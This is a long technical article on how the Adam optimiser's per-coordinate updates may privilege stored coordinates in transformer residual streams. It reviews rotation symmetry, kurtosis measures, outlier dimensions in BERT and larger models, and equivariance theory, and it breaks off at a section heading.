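# Why the Adam optimiser may privilege coordinates, and what that means for interpreting trained networks

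## Coordinates, rotations and the Adam update

Adam is an algorithm for training neural networks. Kingma and Ba published it in 2014, and it became the usual choice for language models. It scales the change to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so the path of training depends on the coordinates used to store the weights. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, many of those coordinates are arbitrary. The layers communicate through one running vector per token, and rotating that vector while adjusting the neighbouring weights to match leaves the network's function exactly the same. In trained transformers, though, a few coordinates hold values many times larger than the others, and single coordinates match interpretable properties of text slightly better than random directions do. Something in the model or its training must break the symmetry.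 Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested other explanations and provisionally settled on Adam. The cause matters for mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer what networks compute, because it affects whether a single coordinate is worth studying.

### The residual stream and its symmetry

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with MLP layers, which are small networks that process each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication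 channel that all layers use to exchange information and that does no processing itself.

The symmetry comes from how the layers use the stream. A layer reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix, and it writes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. An embedding matrix writes the initial vector, and an unembedding matrix reads the final one to score the possible next tokens. All of these steps are linear, and the 2021 paper concluded that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change what the model does.

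*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) turned the observation into a theorem. Let h be the residual vector, with d entries, and let Q be a d × d orthogonal matrix, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity, so multiplying by Q preserves lengths and angles. Suppose we replace every writing matrix W, including the embedding, with QW, and every reading matrix W with WQᵀ. The stream now starts as Qh instead of h. The first layer reads WQᵀQh = Wh, so its interior receives the same numbers as before and computes the same result. The new writing matrix rotates that result by Q before it is added to the already rotated stream, so the sum is Q times the old sum. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, until the Qᵀ in the unembedding cancels the rotation.

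Before each read from the stream, a normalisation rescales the vector h to a standard size. The simplest form, RMSNorm, divides h by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation does not change the length of h, so normalising and then rotating gives the same vector as rotating and then normalising.

This is a large family of equivalent networks. At a width of 768, the size of a small language model, rotations have 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 degrees of freedom, and every rotation gives a network that computes the same function. Engineers already use this symmetry. *SliceGPT*, by Ashkboos and colleagues, rotates the stream onto its directions of greatest variance and deletes the rest, which removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models so that they can run in four-bit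 arithmetic. Unless the architecture changes, however, the whole stream must share a single rotation. SliceGPT uses a different one at each layer, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that this requires an additional matrix on the path between layers.

### Normalisation gains and MLP neurons

Most normalisation layers fix the vector's length and also multiply each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. The second step multiplies the vector by the diagonal matrix diag(γ), where γ is the list of gains. Unless all the gains are equal, this matrix does not commute with a general rotation, so the network as stored is not symmetric under rotation.

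Folding the gains into the next matrix fixes this. A reading matrix W that follows the gains computes W diag(γ) N(h), where N(h) is the normalised vector. We can multiply column i of W by γᵢ, store the product as the new reading matrix, and set all gains to 1. This removes the coordinate-wise stretch without changing the function. LayerNorm, which predates RMSNorm, needs two further changes because it also adds a learned offset and subtracts the mean of the d entries from each of them. The next layer's bias can take over the offset, and SliceGPT folds the mean subtraction into the preceding writing matrices. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the subtraction singles out the all-ones direction, in which every coordinate has the same value. Even unfolded, the subtraction is a poor explanation for special coordinates, because the all-ones direction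 lies at the same angle to every axis and favours none of them.

Folding applies to a finished network, though, and does not make training symmetric. During training, each gain is a separate weight with its own gradient and belongs to one stored coordinate. An architecture with no preferred axes at any point needs single-gain normalisation, which is RMSNorm with one learned scale for the whole vector.

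Folding cannot help inside an MLP layer. The layer computes W_out g(W_in h), where g is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, and the entries after g are the layer's neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a network of two matrices and nothing between them. Rotating that network's middle vector after the first matrix and undoing the rotation before the second leaves the output unchanged. If g is applied between the rotation and its reversal, the output can change. For example, if g is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, it turns the middle vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The two results differ, so the neuron axes are part of the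 function.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a basis "privileged" when something in the architecture makes its axes special. They say the architecture may encourage features to line up with those axes but does not guarantee it. The residual stream has no entry-by-entry nonlinearity to privilege its coordinates in this way.

### The update rules

Training adjusts a list of weights w to reduce a loss L(w), the error on a sample of text. The gradient g lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step against it, with a learning rate η:

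w ← w − ηg

Momentum smooths the direction by keeping a decaying sum of past gradients, with a constant μ a little below 1:

m ← μm + g, then w ← w − ηm

Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, entry by entry:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both start at zero and are too small at first, so at step t Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. Calling the corrected averages m̂ and v̂, the update is

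w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The average v is the second moment. Because Adam divides by its square root, a weight whose gradients are always small takes steps about as large as a weight whose gradients are always large, provided both are equally consistent in sign.

At the first step, the corrections make m̂ equal to g and v̂ equal to g², so each weight moves up or down by almost exactly η, whatever the size of its gradient. Later steps vary more, but *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) proves that no weight moves by more than η√((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)) in one step, which is 10η for the common settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Because this limit applies to each weight separately, Adam's possible steps lie within a cube whose faces line up with the stored axes, and rotating those axes would change which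 steps the cube contains.

### What rotation does to a step

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) defines rotation-equivariance, the property that separates SGD from Adam. An optimiser is rotation-equivariant if rotating both the loss and the starting point, with the same data in the same order, rotates every later point of the training run in the same way. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) describes the same property as an experiment in which one rotates the parameters, trains, and then undoes the rotation. The result is the same model as training without the rotation if the optimiser is SGD, but a different one if it is Adam.

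For SGD the proof takes one line. Rotating the weights by Q rotates the gradient by Q too, by the chain rule, so the new step lands at

Qw − ηQg = Q(w − ηg)

which is the rotated copy of the old landing point. Momentum inherits the property, since it only adds up past gradients with fixed weights and a rotated sum is the sum of rotated terms.

Adam loses rotation equivariance when it squares the gradient's entries. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, attributes this to the fact that squaring a vector's entries and then rotating the result is not the same as rotating the vector first and then squaring. For example, squaring the entries of (3, 1) gives (9, 1), which a 45-degree rotation turns into (5.66, 7.07). Rotating (3, 1) first gives (1.41, 2.83), whose squared entries are (2, 8).

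Suppose the gradient at the start of training is (3, 1). Ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign, Adam's first step is (1, 1). If another programmer stores the same two weights along axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam's first step is again (1, 1). In the original axes, that step is (1.41, 0). The two steps are 45 degrees apart, even though both programmers start at the same point with the same loss.

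| Optimiser | Step in the stored axes | Step in the rotated axes | The rotated step, mapped back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) | (3, 1) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Scalar-Adam | (1.34, 0.45) | (0.63, 1.26) | (1.34, 0.45) |

Both of Adam's steps reduce the loss at nearly the same rate, by 4 units per unit of learning rate in one case and 4.24 in the other, but they lead to different points. The last row shows scalar-Adam, a variant in which all weights share one second moment, here the mean of the squared gradient entries. That mean is 5 in either set of axes because rotation preserves length, so scalar-Adam takes the same step in both. The discrepancy therefore comes from adapting each weight separately, and an optimiser can adapt its overall step size without causing it.

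Some changes of axes do not affect Adam's step. If the axes are turned by 90 degrees instead of 45, the gradient becomes (−1, 3) and the step becomes (−1, 1), which maps back to (1, 1), the same step as in the original axes. Singh shows that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs never makes a difference to Adam, since squaring removes signs and does not depend on order.

These examples rotate a list of weights, whereas the transformer's symmetry rotates an activation vector. Rotating the residual stream by Q multiplies each reading matrix by Qᵀ on one side and each writing matrix by Q on the other. This rotates the rows of the reading matrices and the columns of the writing matrices, all by Q. Together, these changes are one large rotation of the whole list of weights, so everything above applies.

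Suppose, as an idealised case, that the architecture has single-gain normalisation, the optimiser is equivariant, and the initial weights are drawn independently from one bell curve, so that their distribution looks the same in all rotated axes. Then for each run there is an equally likely run that starts from rotated weights and ends at the rotated network. Over many random seeds, a stored coordinate of the stream therefore cannot differ systematically from a random direction. This argument fails for Adam, but its failure doesn't show that the coordinates become special, because an optimiser can follow different paths in different axes and still arrive at networks whose coordinates look unremarkable. Whether the coordinates become special, and in what way, has to be measured.

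### Three meanings of a privileged basis

When researchers call the residual stream's basis privileged, they may be referring to any of at least three different findings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The oldest finding is that values along some coordinates are distributed differently from those along random directions, typically with a few enormous entries. This statistical difference doesn't show what the coordinates do. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) remarks that researchers have so far described the privileged basis only as a set of anomalous axes, without a functional role.

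A basis can also be privileged in its content, if single coordinates track nameable properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. Or it can be privileged by recurrence, if independently trained models end up with matching coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two because only content requires an outside notion of meaning. They test both with the same procedure. For each target, such as a unit of another model or a grammaticality label, they pick the coordinate that correlates with it best on one set of stimuli and measure the correlation on held-out stimuli. Then they randomly rotate the model's activations and repeat the procedure. If the native axes were arbitrary, rotation would not change the score.

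The procedure allows for reordered coordinates and flipped signs, as any test of recurrence must. These are exactly the changes that make no difference to Adam's behaviour, so even if Adam drove all models towards the same axes, there would be no reason to expect the 5th coordinate of one model to match the 5th of another.

A coordinate can have one of the three kinds of privilege without the others. A coordinate whose value is huge and nearly constant stands out statistically but carries almost no information about the text. An axis may recur in several models even if no one can name what it tracks. A coordinate with values of ordinary size may follow a property such as grammatical number slightly better than a random direction would. A coordinate can also have content in this sense without having a single meaning. De Varda and colleagues ask only whether a unit carries more information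 about a property than a random direction does, and a unit can pass that test while responding to many unrelated things.

### Kurtosis

Most of the training experiments measure privilege in the statistical sense, usually with kurtosis. The kurtosis of a set of numbers is the average fourth power of their distance from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. Because fourth powers magnify large distances, a few extreme values can dominate the result. A Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

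Elhage, Lasenby and Olah first counted values larger than 6 in absolute size, but they wanted a measure that did not depend on a threshold. They treated the d entries of one token's residual vector as a sample, computed its kurtosis, and averaged over many tokens. For example, adding a single entry of 20 to 999 entries from a standard Gaussian raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 83.

Two variants of kurtosis are in use. Caples and Neuhaus report excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a Gaussian scores 0. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) first compute each coordinate's root-mean-square value across tokens, which gives d values for a layer of width d. They then divide the mean fourth power of these values by the square of their mean square, without subtracting a mean. The result is 1 when all the values are equal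 and approaches d when one is much larger than the rest.

| Measure | Sample | Value for random directions | Value when one coordinate dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token kurtosis (Elhage and colleagues) | the d entries of one token's vector | 3 | close to d |
| Excess kurtosis (Caples and Neuhaus) | entries of a residual vector, minus 3 from the result | 0 | close to d − 3 |
| Kurtosis of root-mean-square values (He and colleagues) | one typical size per coordinate | between 1 and 3 | d |

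The baselines differ, so a kurtosis of 3 does not mean the same thing in every paper. Both measures pick up coordinates that are persistently large, but only per-token kurtosis picks up a sparse code in which different coordinates are large for different tokens. For example, if every token has one entry of 20, at a different place each time, per-token kurtosis stays near 83. The measure of He and colleagues falls to about 1, because all coordinates are equally large over many tokens.

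Random directions have a kurtosis of about 3 because their entries are approximately Gaussian. A standard way to generate one is to draw d independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the list to length 1. If a model stores each feature along a random direction, a token's vector is a weighted sum of such lists, so its entries are approximately Gaussian too, since a sum of independent Gaussian numbers is Gaussian. For a random direction in d dimensions, the expected kurtosis, calculated without subtracting the mean, is 3d/(d + 2), or 2.995 at the width of 1,280 that Elhage and colleagues used in 2023. The residual vectors of their trained model had a kurtosis far above 3 in the stored axes, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation.

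A high kurtosis is thus good evidence that the stored axes are not random directions, but a kurtosis of 3 is much weaker evidence that they are. Elhage and colleagues note that if the strengths of the features were Gaussian, a model could devote one coordinate to each feature, the most privileged arrangement possible, and still score 3. They think this unlikely because many features seem to be sparse (absent from most tokens). This argument is weaker when each coordinate mixes many features, since sums of many small independent contributions look Gaussian even if the contributions themselves do not. A coordinate's slight preference for some features over others would then hardly show in the tails. Kurtosis also doesn't depend on which coordinate holds which value, so shuffling the entries of every token's vector independently would leave the per-token score unchanged while destroying any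 link between a coordinate and a meaning, or between the coordinates of two models.

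## What trained language models show along their own coordinates

Researchers noticed unusual coordinates in released language models, usually while trying to make the models smaller, before anyone connected these coordinates with Adam. Any explanation has to account for their measurements, but the measurements alone cannot identify the cause. Each released model was trained with one architecture, one optimiser and one number format, and nobody can vary these after training.

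### Outlier dimensions in BERT

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, studied BERT, a family of models trained to fill in words masked out of a text. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm. They called a coordinate an outlier if both its learned gain and offset were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. Of the 768 coordinates in BERT-base, the standard 12-layer model, two met this criterion, numbers 308 and 381. Up to 95% of the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text had abnormally large values at these coordinates.

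Setting the gain and offset of both coordinates to zero in every layer of BERT-base, a change to 48 numbers, raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. In RoBERTa, a later variant, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Zeroing two random coordinates in BERT-base gave a loss of 2.31, averaged over 1,000 draws. The size of the weights was not the only reason for the damage. Zeroing the 24 largest offsets in BERT-base, wherever they occurred, along with the matching gains, raised the loss only to 3.42. Removing the same coordinate from every layer did the most damage.

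The model could learn language-understanding tasks almost as well without coordinates 308 and 381. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed both before fine-tuning, the score on each task fell by between 0.7 and 2.9 points. Removing just one of them after fine-tuning mainly affected one task, which made the two coordinates look specialised. Removing 308 lowered scores by 23.4 points on a test of sentence similarity and 2.2 on a test of grammaticality, while removing 381 lowered the same scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points.

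Unlike most later transformers, BERT normalises the stream itself after each layer has added its output, so the gains multiply every coordinate of the running sum. We cannot fold these gains into the next matrix, because part of the stream bypasses it. A large gain can therefore make a coordinate large directly. Kovaleva and colleagues attribute the outliers to large gains and offsets at the same coordinate in many layers. This explains how the trained network produces the outliers, but not why training enlarged those particular gains.

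GPT-2 normalises a copy of the stream before each layer, so the normalisation gains do not act on the stream itself. GPT-2 has outliers too. Zeroing the weights that write to one outlier coordinate raised the loss of GPT-2 Large only from 3.0 to 3.2, but doing this for six coordinates at once multiplied its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by more than 300.

Kovaleva and colleagues made two smaller observations about the origin of the outliers. They trained a BERT model of width 512 from scratch and saw the gains and offsets start to diverge after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall. By the end, one coordinate was an outlier, whereas the published model of the same design has two. They also found that Google's and Hugging Face's copies of BERT-base had outliers at different positions and with different signs. Adam would produce this pattern, since it works the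 same way if coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped. So would the gains, or any other cause that treats all stored coordinates alike.

### Outliers in larger models

Outliers became an engineering problem when language models grew to billions of parameters. To save memory, engineers store numbers in 8 bits, which allows 255 evenly spaced levels from −127 to 127. The simplest scheme spaces the levels so that the largest number just fits. If the largest value is 3, the levels are 0.024 apart. A single value of 60 widens the spacing to 0.47, so every number smaller than about 0.24 in magnitude rounds to zero.

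Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, traced the failure of 8-bit storage in large models to unusually large values in a few coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached 6 in absolute value in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. Outlier values were up to 20 times larger than those in other coordinates. In models of about 6.7 billion parameters, outliers appeared in every layer and at 75% of token positions. One sequence contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates.

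Zeroing those six coordinates raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing six random ones raised it by about 0.1%. The larger rise is equivalent to a loss increase of 1.9 to 2.4, close to the 2.2 increase in BERT-base. Keeping the outlier coordinates in 16 bits and storing the other 99.9% of values in 8 bits left a 13-billion-parameter model at its original perplexity of 12.45, whereas the simplest 8-bit scheme raised it to 19.08.

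Dettmers and colleagues describe an abrupt change at 6.7 billion parameters. But BERT-base already has outliers at about 110 million parameters, so scale probably has more effect on how many layers and tokens cross a fixed threshold than on whether large coordinates exist.

Zeroing a coordinate can badly damage a model even if the coordinate carries little information about the text. If its value is nearly the same for every token, zeroing it removes a constant that later layers rely on and changes the scale of everything else. Suppose a stream of width 4,096 has six entries of size 20 and the rest of size 1. Normalisation divides by the root mean square, which is 1.26 with the six large entries and 1.00 without them, so zeroing them before normalisation makes every remaining normalised value 26% larger. Setting each coordinate to its average over many tokens would preserve the constant and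 nearly preserve the scale, so it would measure only what the variation contributes. BERT's recovery after fine-tuning is consistent with this explanation, since weights can readjust to a missing constant more easily than to missing information.

The pattern has persisted. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that GPT-2 Medium and other pretrained models have outliers in fixed channels at every token position, whatever the input, with the most extreme values at the first token. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds related outliers in activations, weights and attention, and attributes them to the softmax in attention, which turns attention scores into proportions that add up to one. De Varda and colleagues (2026) had to discard the first token of every sentence because its activations were orders of magnitude larger than the rest in most of their models, which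 include Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 from 2025. This finding concerns whole vectors, however, so it doesn't show how many coordinates are responsible.

### Testing the axes for recurrence and content

De Varda and colleagues looked for the two other kinds of privilege, recurrence and content, in 12 released models from six families. The models, which have 124 million to 3 billion parameters, are four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of Llama 3.2, and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. All but Mamba are transformers. Mamba replaces attention with a running state that it updates at each token, but it also has a residual stream.

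For the comparison between models, they ran 627 English sentences through each one and averaged the stream over the tokens of each sentence. Every coordinate thus yields a list of 627 numbers, its response profile. Their procedure pairs each coordinate j of a target model Y with its best match i(j) in the source model X on training sentences, and the alignment score averages the held-out correlations:

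score = (1/d_Y) Σⱼ σⱼ ρ(X_i(j), Y_j)

Here d_Y is the number of target coordinates, ρ is the correlation, and σⱼ is the sign of the pair's correlation in training, which allows for flipped coordinates.

They computed the score for the native axes, for ten random rotations, and for a best rotation found by gradient descent on the score. Across 12 pairs that each included Pythia-160M, the native axes scored 0.27 on average and the randomly rotated axes 0.25. The average difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and it was positive in every pair. The pair made up of two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds had the highest native score, 0.30, but rotation lowered its score by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

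The same score works for other targets. In one test the targets were voxels, small cubes of brain tissue whose activity a scanner recorded while nine volunteers read the sentences. Other tests used linguistic labels and human ratings of words.

| Target | Native score minus randomly rotated score | Cases with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of another language model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
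| Brain responses to 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain responses to 243 other sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| True or false category, such as caterpillars as insects or as gems | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of how strongly a word evokes each sense | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
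| Ratings of a word's emotional tone | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The brain correlations are low, at 0.065 and 0.071 for the native axes. The recordings are noisy. Even the voxels that de Varda and colleagues selected for reliability had correlations of only about 0.09 and 0.13 between sessions. Rotation lowered the brain correlations by 17% in the first set of sentences and 27% in the second.

These differences are small but consistent across 12 models. The evidence is somewhat narrower than that number suggests, because four of the models are versions of GPT-2 and three are versions of Mamba. Every model-to-model pair also includes Pythia-160M, so the confidence interval covers variation among the models paired with it but not the effect of choosing it as the reference.

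A few very large coordinates could also produce such a gap without any alignment of content. Suppose a stream has three independent coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 20 and two with a standard deviation of 1, and the target is an equal mix of the two small ones. The target is not aligned with any axis, yet the best native coordinate correlates with it at 0.71. An axis that mixes all three coordinates equally correlates at only 0.07, because the large coordinate accounts for nearly all of its variance. If we first rescale the coordinates to the same standard deviation and then rotate, the mixed axis reaches 0.82. De Varda and colleagues standardise every axis, but it is unclear from their description whether they do this before or after the rotation. Doing it afterwards would not help, since rescaling an axis does not change its correlation with the target. Discarding the first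 tokens, which they found had inflated their results, removes what is probably the worst case.

### How far the native axes are from the best ones

The best rotation does much better than the native axes on the model and feature targets, and somewhat better on the brain data. Across all language-responsive voxels, the scores for the first set of sentences were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation, so the native axes improve on random ones by about a third as much as the best rotation does. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical". On the linguistic features, a single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks reached held-out correlations of 0.78 for grammaticality, 0.68 for word endings and 0.58 to 0.60 for the rest. The native axes beat random ones by only a few hundredths.

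This ceiling is easy to reach on the feature tasks. The 16 tasks have only 23 targets (14 yes-or-no labels and nine ratings), so a rotation of a stream with hundreds of coordinates can point a separate axis towards each one. The best rotation is then close to a set of linear probes, which are weighted sums of all coordinates fitted to predict a property. Unsurprisingly, the best direction in the whole space beats the best of several hundred fixed ones. The comparison between models is a harder test because a single rotation has to fit hundreds of targets at once.

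In a related measurement of how many coordinates a probe relies on, de Varda and colleagues fitted a linear predictor of each property to the standardised coordinates and computed the kurtosis of its weights. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the native basis than after random rotation. They suggest that this concentration might limit interference between different computations, but they did not test the idea.

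They also tracked the native advantage through training, using 29 checkpoints of Pythia models in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each checkpoint they compared two models of the same size with different random seeds. The advantage averaged 0.003 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end, after 143,000 steps. Most of the growth came after about step 30,000. In the four larger sizes, the alignment score itself peaked between steps 500 and 2,000 and then fell while the advantage kept growing, so the advantage is not a by-product of the models' coordinates becoming more alike in general.

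Training therefore creates most of the advantage. The architecture could still be the cause. Normalisation gains usually all start at 1 and can favour some coordinates only after training has made them differ, so a check at step 0 would miss their effect.

Mamba has no softmax attention but shows the same content gap, so the gap does not require the softmax-based mechanism that *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* proposes for outliers.

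De Varda and colleagues name Adam as a possible source but do not compare optimisers. They propose that it acts through the MLP neurons, whose axes the nonlinearity makes special. Adam separately scales the update of each weight that connects a neuron to a residual coordinate. If a coordinate takes most of its input from a few neurons, it may respond to the same things they do, and two models with similar neurons would then have similar coordinates. Checking whether the best-matched coordinates draw mostly on a few well-matched neurons would test part of this without new training.

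The matching score comes from Khosla and colleagues (2026), who applied it in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* to vision and audio networks and to sensory areas of the brain. According to de Varda and colleagues, who include Khosla, the native axes in those networks and brain areas come much closer to the best rotation than they do in language models. They suggest that this is because language requires the same units to serve many purposes. For the artificial networks, a simpler explanation may be the difference in architecture. Convolutional networks, the usual design for vision, apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately, as MLP layers do but the residual stream does not.

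### Directions defined by the prediction

Two works from August 2026 also refer to axes and privilege, but in them the terms describe directions that the model's output defines. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), Oskin uses "axis" for the direction along which the unembedding matrix scores a token. He trained nine copies of a 125-million-parameter transformer, and five converged. In those five, attention's output to the residual stream was at an angle of 75 to 96 degrees to the final prediction in every layer.

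Oskin argues that this keeps the prediction clear of attention's averaging across tokens. Turning the vectors that attention averages by 10 degrees towards the unembedding directions increased the loss 64 times as much as a random turn of the same size. When each token kept its own turned vector instead of averaging it with others, the ratio fell to 1.05. This is good causal evidence about attention in a small model, but it isn't evidence about stored coordinates. If we rotate the whole network, the unembedding directions rotate with the stream and all these angles stay the same, so a network could have this structure even if training treated every basis alike.

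One of Oskin's results seems to conflict with recurring axes, though both findings can be true. He rotated two trained models so that their unembedding matrices matched as well as possible, then compared the directions each model used for concepts in its intermediate layers. The two models' directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the same as random orientations. But an average angle over a whole set of directions is a coarse measure, and an extra correlation of 0.02 at single coordinates would hardly change it.

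Oskin's experiment with a chosen basis is more relevant. He drew a random basis before training and penalised correlations between the activations along its different axes. Seven of the eight models converged, and all seven adopted the basis. They did as well as ordinary models on two language benchmarks, though perplexity rose from 19.1 to 19.5. Unlike ordinary transformers, these models also had a fixed rotation built into the middle of the network. Even so, a small model can apparently organise its activations along arbitrary axes with little loss in performance, which suggests that the task does little to favour the stored axes. Oskin trained all the models with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, so the experiment cannot show what the optimiser contributes.

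Guda makes a broader claim about privilege in an unreviewed post on the forum LessWrong, presenting results from the preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*. The method removes the unembedding direction of the model's predicted token from the residual stream, then sorts the remaining directions by how much activations vary along them across prompts. Guda then scrambled groups of these directions in ten models while they generated text. Scrambling the group with the most variance changed the first token for 64% of prompts. Scrambling the next group made the text diverge after five or six tokens on average, and scrambling 12 random directions made it diverge after about 23.

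Guda calls this ordering privileged and distinguishes it from the fixed coordinates that Elhage and colleagues studied. Part of the effect may be due to the size of the disturbance, because activations vary most along the first group and scrambling it probably moves them furthest. The random control matched the number of directions but not their variance, and Guda acknowledges that this control is imperfect.

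The post also reports that the predicted token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation. It finds this striking, but near-perpendicularity is expected at a width of 4,096, where two random directions typically lie within about a degree of 90. If anything, the measured angles are smaller than chance would produce. Like Oskin's angles, they would stay the same if the stream were rotated, so they are not evidence for or against Adam's role.

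### Large coordinates and meaningful ones

The outliers and the native axes' advantage in content may have different causes. The outliers found so far are a handful of coordinates per model, whereas the alignment score averages over every coordinate of the target. If two of 768 target coordinates were outliers, as in BERT-base, and rotation lowered their correlation from 1 to 0, the average would fall by 0.0026, about an eighth of the 0.021 that de Varda and colleagues measured. Most of the gap must therefore come from slight advantages at many ordinary coordinates, unless large coordinates dominate the rotated axes as described above.

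Correlation ignores a coordinate's average and scale, so being large doesn't raise a coordinate's alignment score. Slightly better alignment at coordinates of ordinary size barely affects kurtosis. An experiment that swaps the optimiser and measures only kurtosis can therefore show whether Adam produces the large coordinates, but not whether it also produces the meaningful ones.

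## Theory: how coordinate-wise updates change the solution

Measurements of released models cannot separate Adam's effect from that of the architecture. In a small enough model, though, we can prove which update rules depend on the choice of axes and measure how much that changes the result. Singh does both in a single-author preprint from August 2026. The experiments are small, mostly on matrices no larger than 2,000 × 200 and transformers of two to six layers. The measured effects might change at larger scale, although the proofs would still hold.

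### A model with hidden axes

Suppose a model makes its predictions with an n × n matrix W but stores W as a product of two factors, U and V, with n rows and k columns each:

W = UVᵀ

The loss depends only on W = UVᵀ. If Q is a k × k orthogonal matrix, replacing U with UQ and V with VQ leaves W unchanged, because (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ. The k columns are therefore hidden axes. Storing the factors requires choosing a set of these axes, but the choice does not affect W.

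Transformers contain many such products. If one layer writes to the residual stream with a matrix W_out and a later layer reads from it with W_in, the direct path between them is the product W_in W_out, apart from normalisation. This product's hidden axes are the coordinates of the stream. Attention heads also have hidden axes. A head scores how relevant one token is to another using a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and the scores depend on these matrices only through their product W_QᵀW_K.

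Multiplying the factors by a rotation Q also multiplies their gradients by Q. Two runs that start from rotated copies of the same factors will therefore stay equivalent if rotating the gradients rotates the optimiser's updates in the same way.

### Which update rules ignore the hidden axes

Consider a memoryless rule, one that computes its update Φ(G) from the current gradient G alone. It ignores the hidden axes if Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every gradient G and every orthogonal Q. Singh shows that this holds exactly when the rule has the form

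Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

where H is any function that takes the n × n matrix GGᵀ and returns another n × n matrix. The preprint credits the result to a 2021 paper by Villar and colleagues and supplies a proof in matrix notation.

The entries of GGᵀ are the dot products between the rows of the gradient G, so they determine the lengths of the rows and the angles between them, which a rotation preserves. Multiplying G on the left by H replaces each row with a weighted sum of the rows. An equivariant rule can therefore combine the rows with any weights that depend only on these lengths and angles.

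Since (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GQQᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ, the rotation does not affect H, and the update becomes H(GGᵀ)GQ, which is the old update times Q. Conversely, the reflection that fixes every row of G and reverses all directions perpendicular to the rows leaves G unchanged, so it must also leave the update unchanged. Each row of the update therefore lies in the span of the rows of G, so it is a weighted sum of them. Any two gradients with the same GGᵀ are rotated copies of each other, so they must share the same weights, which therefore depend only on GGᵀ.

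If the gradient has only one row, GGᵀ is a single number, and an equivariant rule can only rescale the gradient. Adam's first step turns (3, 1) into (1, 1), which points in a different direction, so Adam is not equivariant. Singh also proves that no rule applying the same nonlinear function to each entry is equivariant. The theorem does not cover Adam's later steps, which depend on its running averages, but one step that is not equivariant is enough to separate two equivalent runs.

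Several optimisers pass this test. For gradient descent, H is a constant. Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, sets all the nonzero singular values of its momentum matrix to 1. Any matrix is a sum of patterns, each the product of a unit column and a unit row, and the singular values are the strengths of these patterns. Without momentum, Muon amounts to choosing H = (GGᵀ)^(−1/2). Scalar-Adam, which has one second moment for all weights, also passes, although its updates depend on past gradients.

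### The test by norms

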